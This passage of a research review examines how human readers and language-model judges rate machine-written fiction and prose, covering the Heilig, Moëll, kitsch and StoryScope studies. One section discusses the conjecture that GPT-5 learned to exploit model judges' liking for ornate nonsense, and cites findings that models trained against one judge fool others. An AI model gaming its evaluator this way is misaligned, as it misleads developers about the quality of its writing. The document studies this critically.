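where x_if is the amount of feature f in the text and w_jf is how much the reader cares about it. In practice they trained a separate classifier for each reader on pairs of texts. Suppose a reader marks story A above story B, and A's sentences are four words longer on average while its vocabulary is less varied. The classifier receives those differences along with the reader's choice, and after many such pairs it can guess which of two texts the reader will prefer. The researchers then calculated how much each feature had helped with the guessing and grouped readers whose results looked alike.

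Readers fell into two groups. One, mainly people without literary training, responded most to readability and rich language. The other, mainly experts, responded most to how themes develop, variety of expression and changes in feeling over the story. This fits the other studies, since current assistants produce readable, richly worded prose almost by default.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the measure of feature importance shows that sentence length helps predict a reader's choices, but not whether that reader likes or dislikes long sentences. Second, no collection had both experts and lay readers. Business students read synopses by amateurs and a small model, for example, while critics and writers read stories from *The New Yorker* alongside ones by GPT-4. Readers may therefore have differed because of the texts they read or the questions they answered, and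 not only because of their training. Ismayilzada and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both groups the same kinds of texts, as did Chakrabarty and colleagues.

All 101 readers were human, but the method doesn't require human readers. A researcher could treat a model judge as another reader, train a classifier on its choices and see which group it falls into. If model judges and general readers like machine stories for the same reasons, they should end up in the same group.

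### General readers and newer machine stories

Sears and Weisberg's *Bot or not* (2026), a larger experiment, also found that general readers favored machine stories. Each participant read one story, by a person or by ChatGPT, and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. The preprint reports 1,498 participants in this part of the study. The published version had 1,682 and used six stories on comparable themes, three by people and three by ChatGPT, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*.

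Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) reported that the machine stories scored 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement. These differences are small, much closer to the near tie among Tutone's readers than to the gap of more than a point in the five-sentence stories.

The researchers told each participant that the author was a person or ChatGPT, and this label was sometimes false. People gave higher ratings when they believed that a person had written the story. But the researchers gave both labels to both kinds of story, so the labels can't explain the machine stories' lead.

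The number of stories is a more serious limitation than the number of readers. With 1,682 people, the study could measure opinion of those six stories quite precisely. Its results are much weaker evidence about human and machine stories in general, because one weak human story out of three would lower the human average. Ismayilzada and colleagues had the opposite problem, with hundreds of stories but only five general readers per story.

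Another 905 people each read one story of each kind and guessed which was which. They were right about 40 percent of the time in one experiment and 52 percent in another, whereas general readers of the five-sentence stories had been right 81 percent of the time. Experience with AI improved their guesses, but familiarity with fiction did not. Recognizing and liking a machine style therefore could not explain why the general readers in this study chose machine stories. Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University who was not involved, told reporters that models learn to be average and inoffensive enough to appeal to nearly everyone.

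Readers can prefer AI stories even when the human authors are professionals. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories over one by my favorite* describes an informal blind vote organized by the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence. On average, the 964 voters rated the AI stories above those by established authors, and an AI story came top. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the voters chose to take part and the vote covered only eight stories, but it is some evidence against the claim that machine stories win only against amateurs.

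Literary training may not keep readers from favoring machine-like prose either. In 2026 the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced allegations of machine authorship. Allegations don't establish who wrote a story, so this can't be counted as a case of a jury preferring machine writing, but it is a reason not to assume that a human jury would always reject such prose. The experts in the experiments judged writing from older models, and they came to prefer even one of those models' writing after it was fine-tuned.

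### How closely judges follow general readers

In their overall preference between human and machine stories, model judges are closer to general readers than to experts, but they favor machine stories more strongly than general readers do. The direct evidence is from the five-sentence stories, where machine writing's lead in creativity was about one and a half times as large among the judges as among the readers, and its lead in the other three qualities was about twice as large. Tutone's results fit the same pattern, with readers slightly preferring machine writing and the judge preferring it very strongly.

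Even a judge with exactly the same taste as the public can be expected to exaggerate it somewhat. Suppose that in every pair of stories, 57 of 100 readers prefer the machine's. A judge trained to predict the majority would choose the machine's story every time, turning a slight preference into a unanimous one. It would be right about what most readers want, but its choices would not reflect the preference of the other 43.

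That can't explain the five-sentence stories, though, because those judges gave absolute scores. A judge that matched the average reader would have given the machine stories 3.65 for creativity, not 4.26. Adding more judges doesn't seem to solve the problem. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 agreed with one another much more closely than the general readers did, so using all three is a poor substitute for asking five people who disagree.

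A model judge and readers can agree about the two sets of stories but disagree about individual stories. In Tutone's noisy data, they showed almost no agreement about which human stories were surprising. Outside fiction, judges and people can even disagree about which set is better, as they did over Laurito and colleagues' product descriptions. A model judge might therefore help a developer identify which of two writers general readers prefer, but still be a poor guide to which story to publish.

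## Ornate vocabulary: nonsense sentences and simplified classics

Two researchers tested whether model judges reward ornate language by having them score texts before and after editing, and their results seem to conflict. Christoph Heilig added showy words to plain sentences until they made almost no sense, and OpenAI's GPT models scored the nonsense versions higher. Birger Moëll replaced the sophisticated words in famous passages with common ones, and the judge's scores barely fell.

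### From plain sentences to nonsense

Heilig is a theologian who leads a research group on early Christian stories in Munich, according to LMU's *The discourse around AI has quasi-religious overtones* (2025). He published a first experiment in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5. By March 2026 he had tested models up to GPT-5.4, then the newest.

Heilig started with three short sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He altered them with words from several categories, including bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*. He asked the models to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10, and repeated the tests many times. One of the most extreme versions included the words "corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton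 pooling in existential void". (A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from data, and the eschaton is the end of the world.) The models rated this version highly and consistently scored nonsense above plainer text.

Letting models reason in writing before they answered did not remove the effect. Reasoning might help a model notice that nothing can bleed through a hash, but the model could also use the extra steps to invent an interpretation, perhaps that a body is dissolving into data. Critics do the same with difficult poems, and a request to rate "literary quality" doesn't rule out such interpretations.

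The Star gives no scores for the individual levels, so it is unclear whether the marks rose with every addition or jumped when film noir elements first appeared and then stayed level. The first pattern would mean the models reward ornament for its own sake. The second would mean they reward a little atmosphere, as many readers would, but fail to lower the mark when the text stops making sense.

Nonsense also changed how GPT evaluated arguments, raising some ratings and lowering others, so the models don't always reward strange words. They may do so only when asked about literary merit.

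After the August experiment, Heilig noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment" and suspected that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognize them. But he had published details of the experiment, so a later model's training data could have included his phrases. GPT could also have described them that way simply because they do look like a literary experiment. Anyone repeating the test would need new phrases.

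### Whether people share the blind spot

Henry Shevlin, a researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence who was not involved in the work, agreed that nonsense can bypass a model's judgment. But he doubted that people are very different, since almost every form of intelligence has biases and blind spots. He was more worried about processes with little human oversight, such as academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

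How people learn to write offers some support for this. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, a blog post about taste, quotes a Kenyan writer's memories of the English composition exam at the end of primary school. Pupils memorized lists of "wow words" and learned that a character should never walk if he could stride purposefully, because they expected the markers to reward a rich vocabulary. The post also gives a made-up line, "Her lips were the whispering echo of a granite conundrum", which sounds literary for about half a second before the reader realizes that it means nothing. A reader who is skimming may not notice that the line is meaningless.

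Readers also don't expect all serious writing to make sense. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) reports an experiment with Czech poetry in which readers gave human-written nonsense poems an average of 1.71 for making sense and human-written modern poems 1.61, which is not a significant difference. They did rate the nonsense poems as less serious. If GPT treated Heilig's sentences as experimental verse, it may have been following a convention that people share. However, these ratings were for sense and seriousness, so they don't show whether readers thought the poems were good.

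An example from Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, counts against Shevlin's view. Several human judges unanimously preferred a piece by Google's Gemini to one by a competitor, Model A. One of them complained that Model A's last paragraph mashed together so many earlier metaphors that it "sounds like gibberish". The model judge for EQ-Bench, a public leaderboard, chose Model A's piece and strongly preferred it on almost every quality, including coherence. Surge AI attributes that choice to the number of literary devices in the piece. This is a single example, from a company with an interest in showing that automated grading fails, but it does compare human and model judgments of the same texts.

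A proper test of Shevlin's reply would require human readers to score Heilig's own sentences at every level. The readers would probably like some of the film noir too, so the test would need to show where their scores start to fall and whether the models' scores fall there as well.

### Heilig's conjecture about GPT-5's training

GPT-5's literary prose contained showy images that made little sense. Heilig suspects that OpenAI trained the model using other language models as judges, so that it learned to write what they rate highly instead of what people find coherent.

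A judge that favors ornate vocabulary could easily teach a writing model to use it. If the judge's scores serve as the reward in training, and it gives "it was raining" a 4 and "rain confessed to the gutters" an 8, the model will produce more sentences like the second, even if no person ever reads them.

Heilig's ratings support one part of the theory, that some model judges overrate such prose. Anthropic's Claude also took some of GPT-5's odd prose for literature, so the preference isn't confined to OpenAI's models. We would expect this if GPT-5 had learned to exploit a weakness that many judges share, and other experiments have found that a model trained against one judge can learn to fool others. Heilig warns that companies could pass such effects from one version to the next by using models to judge each other's work, and the preference persisted from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

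But none of this shows how OpenAI trained GPT-5. Successive GPT models probably share much of their data and many methods, which could also explain a preference that persists across them. And the fact that a judge rates nonsense highly doesn't show that it, or any similar judge, ever graded GPT-5's stories.

Human raters could have produced the same style without any model judge. Astral Codex Ten discusses an essay by the blogger Nostalgebraist about the fiction of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025. R1 filled its stories with "eyeball kicks", flashy images that impress at first glance. One machine-written example in the post describes the sound of laughter "pooled on the floorboards like liquid amber". The post speculates that raters with little training rewarded such images, and that they were easy for a model to learn. It could memorize 20 or 30 impressive words, such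 as "echo" and "whisper", and keep joining something abstract to something concrete.

In *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, a user on OpenAI's forum instead blames a high sampling temperature for the "light nonsense" in GPT-5's fiction. Setting the temperature to 0 seemed to fix most of the problem, but the user had also switched to GPT-5-chat, so the improvement could have come from the change of model. Temperature also can't explain why GPT gives high marks to nonsense that someone else wrote.

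The best evidence for Heilig's conjecture would be OpenAI's records of what graded GPT-5's creative writing. Stories saved during training would also support it if the strange images became more common after model judges began scoring the stories. Outsiders could train two copies of an open model on the same story prompts, rewarding one according to a model judge's scores and the other according to human readers' preferences. If only the copy trained on the judge's scores began writing nonsense, that would show the process is possible, but not that it happened at OpenAI.

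### Damaging five famous passages

Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, removed ornament instead of adding it. He took passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Gabriel García Márquez's *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* and George Orwell's *1984*, and wrote six damaged versions of each by hand. DeepSeek R1 scored all 35 texts out of 10 in five runs, and Qwen QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, scored them once as a check.

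| Change to the passage | Points lost, DeepSeek R1 | Points lost, Qwen QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary: common words for sophisticated ones | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery: no metaphors or sensory details | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rhythm: short sentences of uniform length | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Voice: neutral, generic prose | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Structure: simpler, broken-up sentences | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these changes | 5.64 | 3.80 |

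The changes in vocabulary were small. In the opening of *Beloved*, for example, Morrison's "spiteful" house, full of a baby's "venom", became a "mean" house full of a baby's "anger", and the passage's score fell by about half a point. Across all five passages, simplifying the vocabulary lowered scores about a seventh as much as simplifying the structure.

The paper focuses on vocabulary, but removing the imagery lowered R1's scores by hardly any more. This sharpens the contrast with Heilig, because his additions were full of images.

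Much of the average loss from changing structure or voice comes from a single passage in each case. *The Great Gatsby* lost 6.2 points when Moëll simplified its sentences, while the other four passages lost about 1.9 on average. *Mrs Dalloway* lost 5.7 points when he made its voice generic, compared with about 1.5 for the others. These smaller losses are still several times the loss from plainer words, so the larger effect of structure and voice doesn't depend on Fitzgerald or Woolf.

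The study's ranges of uncertainty are too narrow for predicting how R1 would judge other books. The 95 percent range for structure, 2.04 to 3.60, counts repeated scores of the same five passages as though each came from a new passage. Repeated scores of *Mrs Dalloway* show how consistently R1 judges that passage, but not how it would judge a sixth novel.

The edits also differed greatly in size. In the lines from *Beloved* that the paper prints, simplifying the vocabulary changed two of the first 15 words, while making the voice generic changed nearly all of them. A fairer comparison would change about the same amount of text in each edit. Still, the generic version lost 1.7 points even though its phrase "a malevolent presence" is fancier than Morrison's "spiteful".

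The edits for rhythm and structure also overlap, since both break long sentences into short ones. This may partly explain why making all the changes together lowered the score by 5.64 points, when the separate losses add up to 8.08. Moëll suggests instead that the scores reached a floor. That probably contributed, but the fully damaged passages scored between 2 and 5, so most could still have scored lower.

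Vocabulary and imagery had the least effect on QwQ's scores, as they did on R1's. The paper concludes that structure was the single feature with the largest effect for both models, but QwQ took off more for a generic voice, an average of 4.5 points compared with 3.2 for structure. The voice average covers only four of the five passages because a connection error left out *The Great Gatsby*. Even if that passage had lost no points, the average would have been 3.6, still more than for structure.

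Another part of Moëll's study also suggests that difficult language isn't enough to get a high score from R1. He had it rate 30 texts in six classes, from literary novels to anonymous forum posts. A standard formula based on sentence and word length put the news articles at a twelfth-grade reading level and the literary passages at a seventh-grade level. R1 gave the news articles about 6 out of 10 and the literary passages more than 9 on average.

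### What R1 praised and what changed its marks

When R1 explained its marks for the best texts, it often praised their "precise vocabulary" and "word choice". Yet when Moëll replaced those words, R1 lowered its marks by less than half a point on average. A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what determined its answer, and R1 may have produced the kind of praise that reviewers usually give to good books. If reasoning has so little effect on the mark, that might also help explain why the GPT models still favored nonsense when they reasoned.

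But R1's praise and its marks may not conflict, because a precise word need not be ornate. "Mean" is blunt and exact, and a critic could praise it too. R1 scored each version separately, so unless it knew the book, it couldn't tell that a better word had been replaced. The clearest sign of a conflict would be R1 criticizing the vocabulary of the simplified versions but giving them almost the same marks as the originals. Moëll's analysis of the reasoning covers only the 30 original texts, so it can't show whether this happened.

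Voice shows the opposite mismatch. R1 also scored the 30 texts on five qualities, and voice scores differed least between the best and worst classes, by 3.1 points compared with 5.2 for craft. Yet removing the voice from a famous passage was one of the most damaging edits. Voice can matter a great deal within *Mrs Dalloway* without separating good texts from bad ones in general, because an anonymous forum post can have a strong voice and still be badly written.

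### Passages that the judge recognized

In its reasoning, R1 identified 6 of the 30 texts, including four of the five literary passages. It recognized Orwell "immediately" from his essay "Shooting an Elephant", which Moëll had classed as journalism and R1 moved up to literature. The four literary passages it identified averaged 9.5, and the one it didn't, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, scored 8. With only one unidentified passage to compare, that gap could easily be chance.

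Recognizing the original text could hide the effect of plainer words. Someone who knows *Beloved* will probably recognize it from "124 was mean" and may grade the novel instead of the sentence. The versions with simpler vocabulary keep most of the original wording, so they should be the easiest to recognize, and they also lost the fewest points.

Moëll argues that R1 can't have been scoring reputation alone, because its marks fell sharply when he made all the changes. That is true, but heavy rewriting may also have kept R1 from recognizing the books. A judge that adds a point or two to any passage it recognizes would produce the same results.

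To test whether recognition affected the scores, Moëll wrote five passages in the styles of Morrison, García Márquez, Woolf, Kazuo Ishiguro and Baldwin, with new characters and subjects. Over five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the imitations 7.8. He points out that the originals are also better written, so the gap can't measure the effect of fame.

The imitations' scores varied widely. The Morrison imitation, in which a barn holds "the weight of every scream pressed into its beams", averaged 9.0, about the same as the real passage. The Ishiguro imitation averaged 5.8, and R1 most often classed it as news. Ishiguro's narrators tend to speak plainly, so R1 may have rewarded gothic prose and undervalued restraint, which would be closer to what Heilig found. Moëll may also have imitated Morrison better than Ishiguro.

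The Morrison imitation would make a good test of vocabulary because it starts with a high mark and R1 could not have read it before. If replacing its sophisticated words also lowered the mark by only half a point, recognition of the text could not explain the small drop.

### Why both results could be right

Heilig's plain sentences had a lot of room to score higher. Moëll's originals already scored 9 or 10, and they kept most of what made them good after he simplified the words. The same judge could produce both results, as these invented scores illustrate.

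| | Plain words | Ornate words |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 3 | 6 |
| Complex sentences | 8.5 | 9 |

Adding ornate words to simple sentences raises this judge's score by 3 points, and removing them from complex sentences lowers it by half a point. Ornate words affect the score most when a text has little else to reward. Heilig's test uses such a text, because three sentences about a man in the rain leave little room for plot or character.

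Heilig also changed more than the vocabulary. The extreme version ends with photons "whispering prayers", a fragment with no main verb that treats light as a person. In Moëll's terms, this changes the words, imagery, structure and voice at once. R1 responded strongly to changes in structure and voice, so it might also have rated Heilig's nonsense highly for reasons that have little to do with rare words.

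The experiments may have found the same weakness: the judges respond to the general style of literary prose and pay little attention to whether each word is right. That would explain why R1 hardly reacted when a less exact word replaced a better one, and why the GPT models still gave high marks when the words no longer made sense together. Moëll didn't test this directly, because his edits made the passages plainer without making them meaningless. A direct test could swap the nouns in Woolf's sentences and leave everything else unchanged.

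The difference could also come from the models, since Heilig tested judges from OpenAI, while Moëll tested one from DeepSeek and one from Alibaba. It is a little surprising that imagery affected R1's judgments so little, given how many eyeball kicks R1 put into its own stories. Perhaps a model's preferences as a judge differ from its habits as a writer. Testing R1 on Heilig's sentences and GPT-5.4 on Moëll's passages would show how much the results depend on the judge.

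Neither experiment had human readers score the same texts. "Nonsense" was Heilig's own description, which few people would dispute for the bleeding hash but some might for the milder versions. Moëll lists the lack of a human comparison as a limitation. It makes his smallest figure, the 0.41 points R1 took off for "mean" in place of "spiteful", the hardest to interpret. R1 judges vocabulary as readers do if they would take off the same amount, but gives it too little weight if they would take off, say, two points.

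## Stock phrases, stock emotions and hopeful endings

Heilig and Moëll changed many words at a time, so it is hard to tell what a judge was responding to. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) ran a narrower test in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. They removed one phrase, "rather than", and checked whether the score fell. The phrase had begun to irritate them in papers on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language models. Their texts are research papers and assistants' answers, so the results apply to fiction only by analogy.

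### The spread of "rather than"

The researchers counted "rather than" in 4,744 papers from 2019, before many authors used language models to help them write, and in 1,821 papers from 2026. Its rate rose from 0.13 to 0.99 per 1,000 words. "Instead of" became rarer over the same period, so authors weren't just drawing more contrasts of every kind. When GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 of the 2019 papers, it used "rather than" 1.98 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.11 in the originals.

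Most single uses of the phrase bother nobody. Two of the researchers labeled 1,000 sentences that contained it, without knowing which papers the sentences came from. One found 11.5 percent of the 2026 uses annoying, compared with 1.6 percent of the 2019 uses. The other found 8.3 percent of the 2026 uses annoying and none of the 2019 uses. Of the 1,000 sentences, one researcher marked 91 as annoying and the other marked 66, but only 19 were the same.

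But the annoyance adds up over a paper. If each use has the same chance p of annoying a reader, a paper with k uses contains at least one annoying use with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The median 2026 paper had six uses. The chance that at least one of them annoys the reader is 52 percent (1 − 0.885⁶) for the more easily annoyed reader and 41 percent for the other. Both readers had expected the newer sentences to annoy them more, and they could sometimes have guessed a sentence's age from its style, so the exact rates may not hold for other people.

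The annoying uses of "rather than" tended to make one option sound good and the other sound bad, as in "meaningful signals rather than artifacts". In many others, the writers declined to make a stronger claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". This phrasing can seem careful once but like a tic by the eighth time in the same paper.

### What reward models and human raters prefer

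To find out whether reward models favor the phrase, Zamaraeva and colleagues made three versions of each of 424 sentences. An invented example shows the method:

- We treat the scores as estimates rather than facts.
- We treat the scores as estimates.
- We treat the scores as estimates throughout.

The third version replaces the contrast with a neutral clause of about the same length, to control for length, because reward models tend to prefer longer text. Four open reward models then scored each version as the next sentence of the paper.

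All four models preferred the original to the shortened sentence, in 76 to 89 percent of cases. Length explains between about half and 70 percent of the gain in score, depending on the model. For the smallest model, the original clause added 0.88 points on average and the neutral clause added 0.62. For the model with the largest preference, the figures were 2.46 and 1.33. All four still scored the original above the neutral version on average, and preferred it in about 70 percent of cases.

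This remaining preference may come from something other than contrast, because "rather than facts" also tells the reader something that "throughout" does not, and each sentence had only one neutral replacement. The four models all belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, so they may share a quirk. Three of them favored the clause more strongly in sentences that annoyed one of the two readers, but there was no such pattern for the other reader.

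People reward the phrase too. The researchers examined four public collections of preference data, two judged by GPT models and two by people, and estimated how much each phrase changes the odds that raters choose a response, after controlling for length.

| Phrase | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.37 | 1.24 |
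| not only … but | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.41 | 1.13 |
| instead of | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.31 |

An odds ratio of 1.37 means that when two responses are otherwise evenly matched, people choose the one containing "rather than" about 58 percent of the time. GPT-4o chooses it 52 percent of the time, and GPT-4 shows no preference. So people favored this phrase at least as consistently as the model judges did, and a model trained only on human choices could also have learned to overuse it.

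The comparison between people and models is rough because they rated different responses to different prompts. Raters may also have chosen responses containing "rather than" because those responses were better argued. In a fairer test, people and model judges would rate the same three versions of each sentence.

Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from training on comparisons between pairs of answers. A rater who compares two short answers may reward a modest disclaimer without seeing it often enough to tire of it. Similarly, a judge that scores one story at a time may reward a stock phrase without seeing how often it recurs in other stories.

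But their own test of an open model doesn't support this explanation. The developers of Tülu 3 8B released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, and the researchers had each copy write papers. On the 2026 topics, the copy trained only on example answers used "rather than" 0.44 times per 1,000 words, and the copy that had also gone through preference training used it 0.22 times. The phrase appeared in only about a dozen papers at each stage, so the drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a rise. If preference training is responsible, the cause is probably data or methods that commercial developers use and Tülu's developers did not.

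A model that stops using a stock phrase might replace it with a similar one. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers in response to a reviewer, it used "rather than" a little less and "X, not Y" much more. In the experiment by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, models that were forbidden to use their favorite names developed new favorites.

### How far readers agree about slop

Readers who disagree about which uses of a phrase are annoying may also disagree about whole texts. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text slop. Their answers included irrelevance, padding, repetition, errors and an unsuitable tone. Next, three professional copy editors labeled news articles and short answers to search queries, first saying whether each text was slop overall and then marking the faulty passages.

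The editors agreed fairly well about where the faults were. Between 64 and 80 percent of the passages one editor marked overlapped with passages marked by another. But their agreement on whether the text as a whole was slop was little better than chance, with kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. A measure less affected by rare labels gave 0.07 to 0.21.

Three models received the same guide as the editors, and their agreement with the editors' verdicts was also close to zero, with kappas from −0.01 to 0.03. These low scores are weak evidence against the models, because the editors barely agreed with one another and so there was no stable set of verdicts to match.

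The models' leniency is better evidence against them. The editors called about 35 percent of the texts slop, while GPT-5 called 8 percent slop, o3-mini (another OpenAI model) 7 percent and DeepSeek-V3 3 percent. Disagreement among the editors about which texts are slop can't explain that gap, because the gap is in how often each judge used the label.

Asking narrower questions made GPT-5 much less lenient. When Shaib and colleagues asked it about one kind of fault at a time, it found at least one fault in 80 percent of the news articles, and the editors had found one in 82 percent. But GPT-5 mostly marked different text, and covered only about 3 percent of the text the editors had marked. A small model the researchers trained on the editors' marks did better, though the editors had left alone about two thirds of the text it marked.

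News articles and search answers are meant to inform readers, and the editors marked them down for being irrelevant or wrong. Those faults matter less in a story. A judge could overlook padding in a news article and still notice a stale plot in a story.

Some evidence suggests that models attend to style more than plot. *Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gave six models a list of 200 possible story constraints and asked them to choose some. The models consistently favored constraints on style over ones on events, characters or setting, whether the instructions stressed quality, creativity or neither. Choosing constraints is different from scoring a finished story, so this result only hints at how the same models would behave as judges.

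### The argument that language models write kitsch

Plots and feelings can be as formulaic as phrases. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* that formulaic plots and feelings result from how developers train language models. They borrow their definition of kitsch from Tomas Kulka's book *Kitsch and Art*. By this definition, kitsch depicts a subject, such as a child playing or a lost love, that stirs a ready-made emotion in most people. It depicts that subject competently and conventionally, so that everyone recognizes it at once, and adds little to what the audience already felt about it.

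Klinge and colleagues connect this to two stages of training. Pretraining rewards common continuations, so the model tends toward conventional style and familiar emotions. Post-training on human preferences then pushes it toward whatever most people like. The researchers add that a language model has no inner life, and so has nothing of its own to express.

The part about preferences fits the other evidence better than the part about common continuations. Hamilton and Mimno's marker words, such as "Elias", were rare in web text and spread during post-training. The lack of an inner life can't explain why some machine stories are more sentimental than others, because it applies equally to all of them.

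Klinge and colleagues also call kitsch an almost necessary result of current training, which seems too strong. After Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the works of a single author, expert readers slightly preferred its prose to that of trained writers. The kitsch argument therefore describes the usual output of today's assistants better than what a language model can learn to write.

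### Two stories about a drunken father

In the paper's example, the human story is a prizewinner from a flash fiction contest. A man called Tom sits on a park bench with a bottle hidden in his jacket and drinks when nobody is passing. He remembers being drunk in a playground and screaming for his daughter, Bella, while other parents scooped up their children and hurried away, and he still doesn't know where she is.

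GPT-4o reduced this story to a one-sentence premise about a parent's "heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss", then wrote a new story from that premise alone. A man called Sam slumps in a dark room with a whiskey bottle in one hand and a stuffed lion in the other. His daughter, Ellie, who had "golden curls", had begged him to take her outside, but he was too drunk to get up, and a car killed her. Sam can't forgive himself. Then "a flicker of resolve" stirs, and he thinks he could honor her memory by trying to change.

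In the human story, the other parents' reaction shows how frightening Tom has become, and the reader has to work out the rest. The machine story tells the reader outright that Ellie deserved a better father and that Sam's guilt is unbearable, and the stuffed lion is there to make her death sadder.

The method accounts for some of this difference. GPT-4o wrote the new story from a short summary that left out the park bench and the playground and already contained the words "heartbreaking" and "tragic". A person working from that summary might also have written something sentimental. But the summary didn't mention recovery, so GPT-4o added Sam's resolve itself. The paper prints only excerpts from Tom's story, which don't show whether he finds any hope at the end.

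### Kitschier and more enjoyable

Klinge and colleagues produced ten such pairs, each with one contest-winning story and one story by GPT-4o. In a pilot study, 60 people said which story in each pair was kitschier. The votes split almost evenly because participants defined "kitsch" differently. Some used it to mean sentimental, and others badly written or charmingly odd.

In the main study, 101 people therefore chose one of four definitions before reading anything. Each then compared five pairs of stories without being told who had written them.

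| Definition of kitsch | Readers who chose it | Votes that the machine story was kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Plays on stock emotions | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to understand at once | 17 | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% |
| Appeals to a niche or ironic taste | 27 | 42.2% |
| All readers | 101 | 59.5% |

The 59.5 percent total means little because it depends on how many people happened to choose each definition. The first two rows are more informative because they match the definitions scholars use. Under both definitions, readers usually found the machine story kitschier.

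Readers also enjoyed the machine story more in 67 percent of comparisons, and the figure was between about 60 and 72 percent whichever definition they had chosen. General readers showed the same preference in most of the earlier experiments. All the human stories here had won a contest, so weak human writing is a less likely explanation.

For some readers, kitsch was part of the appeal. Among those who defined kitsch as easy to understand, the estimated chance of enjoying the machine story more was 80 percent if they had called that story the kitschier of the two and 52 percent if they had not. This fits hedonic fluency, a psychological theory that people like things more when they can take them in easily. It may also reflect the general liking for typical text that other researchers have found in human raters. But readers who defined kitsch as bad art mostly gave that label to whichever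 story they had enjoyed less.

The study can't show that sentiment caused the enjoyment. The machine stories may also have been clearer, or had plots that were easier to follow in 500 words. The study used only ten pairs, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote all the machine stories.

The study also cannot isolate the effect of a hopeful ending. The definition based on stock emotions described such stories to readers as mostly positive, with any conflict leading to a resolution. A reader who called Sam's story kitsch might have been thinking of the resolve at the end or of the golden curls. No model judge rated the stories, so the study doesn't show whether one would have rated the kitsch at least as enjoyable as these readers did.

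### How machine plots differ from human ones

A much larger collection of stories shows that Sam's story is typical in several ways. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) used a model to infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote stories from the same prompts, averaging nearly 5,000 words. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, also answered 304 questions about every story, such as whether it has subplots and how its main conflict ends.

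| Feature | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's choice settles the outcome | 46% | 69% |
| Conflict ends in understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Protagonist's choices are morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| Bodily sensations convey most emotions | 38% | 81% |

Sam's story has a single plot line and ends with an inner change that he chooses for himself. His grief is described as a "jagged knife" that twists with every breath. Human stories do these things too, but less often, and they jump around in time more. Even so, more than half of the human stories had no subplots.

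The table exaggerates how different the two sets are overall, because Russell and colleagues selected the features that separated them most consistently. Gemini 3 Flash also labeled its own stories, but this is a smaller worry because its labels closely matched people's on a sample of 240 answers.

These habits don't depend on stock phrases. The researchers had Gemini rewrite 278 of its stories to remove clichés, purple prose and similar faults, then tested whether a program could still identify machine stories from the plot features. Its accuracy score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9. A developer who stopped a model from writing "voice barely above a whisper" would still have a model that explains its themes and avoids subplots.

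A tidy ending isn't always hopeful, and *StoryScope* didn't measure hope. A character can come to accept a death, for example, without expecting life to get better. Of the five models, Gemini wrote the tidiest endings and also the bleakest settings.

Better evidence about happy endings comes from an older model, GPT-4. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) sorted stories by how the characters' fortunes rise and fall. Fortunes declined steadily in 14.6 percent of the human stories and 1.3 percent of GPT-4's, and rose steadily in 4.4 percent of the human stories and 13.0 percent of GPT-4's. In more than half of GPT-4's stories, fortunes fell and then recovered, which was also the most common pattern in the human stories. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that characters in machine-written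 science fiction had more positive relationships than those in human-written science fiction.

### Whether judges reward tidy or hopeful endings

All of this concerns what models write. The closest evidence about what judges reward comes from *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which measured how easily a model could guess a story's ending. After each sentence of a story, a model wrote 100 possible endings, and another model checked which ones matched the actual ending. If 85 of the 100 were wrong, the story scored 0.85 for unpredictability at that point.

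They compared the results with scores from the judge for EQ-Bench, the leaderboard whose verdict Surge AI disputed. That judge, Claude Sonnet 4, rates stories on 22 criteria, none of which directly covers tension.

| Stories | Judge's score out of 100 | Wrong guesses in the last fifth of the story |
|---|---|---|
| Ten leading models | 81.9 | 21.5% |
| *The New Yorker* | 78.6 | 60.7% |
| Amateur, selected | 60.9 | 31.1% |
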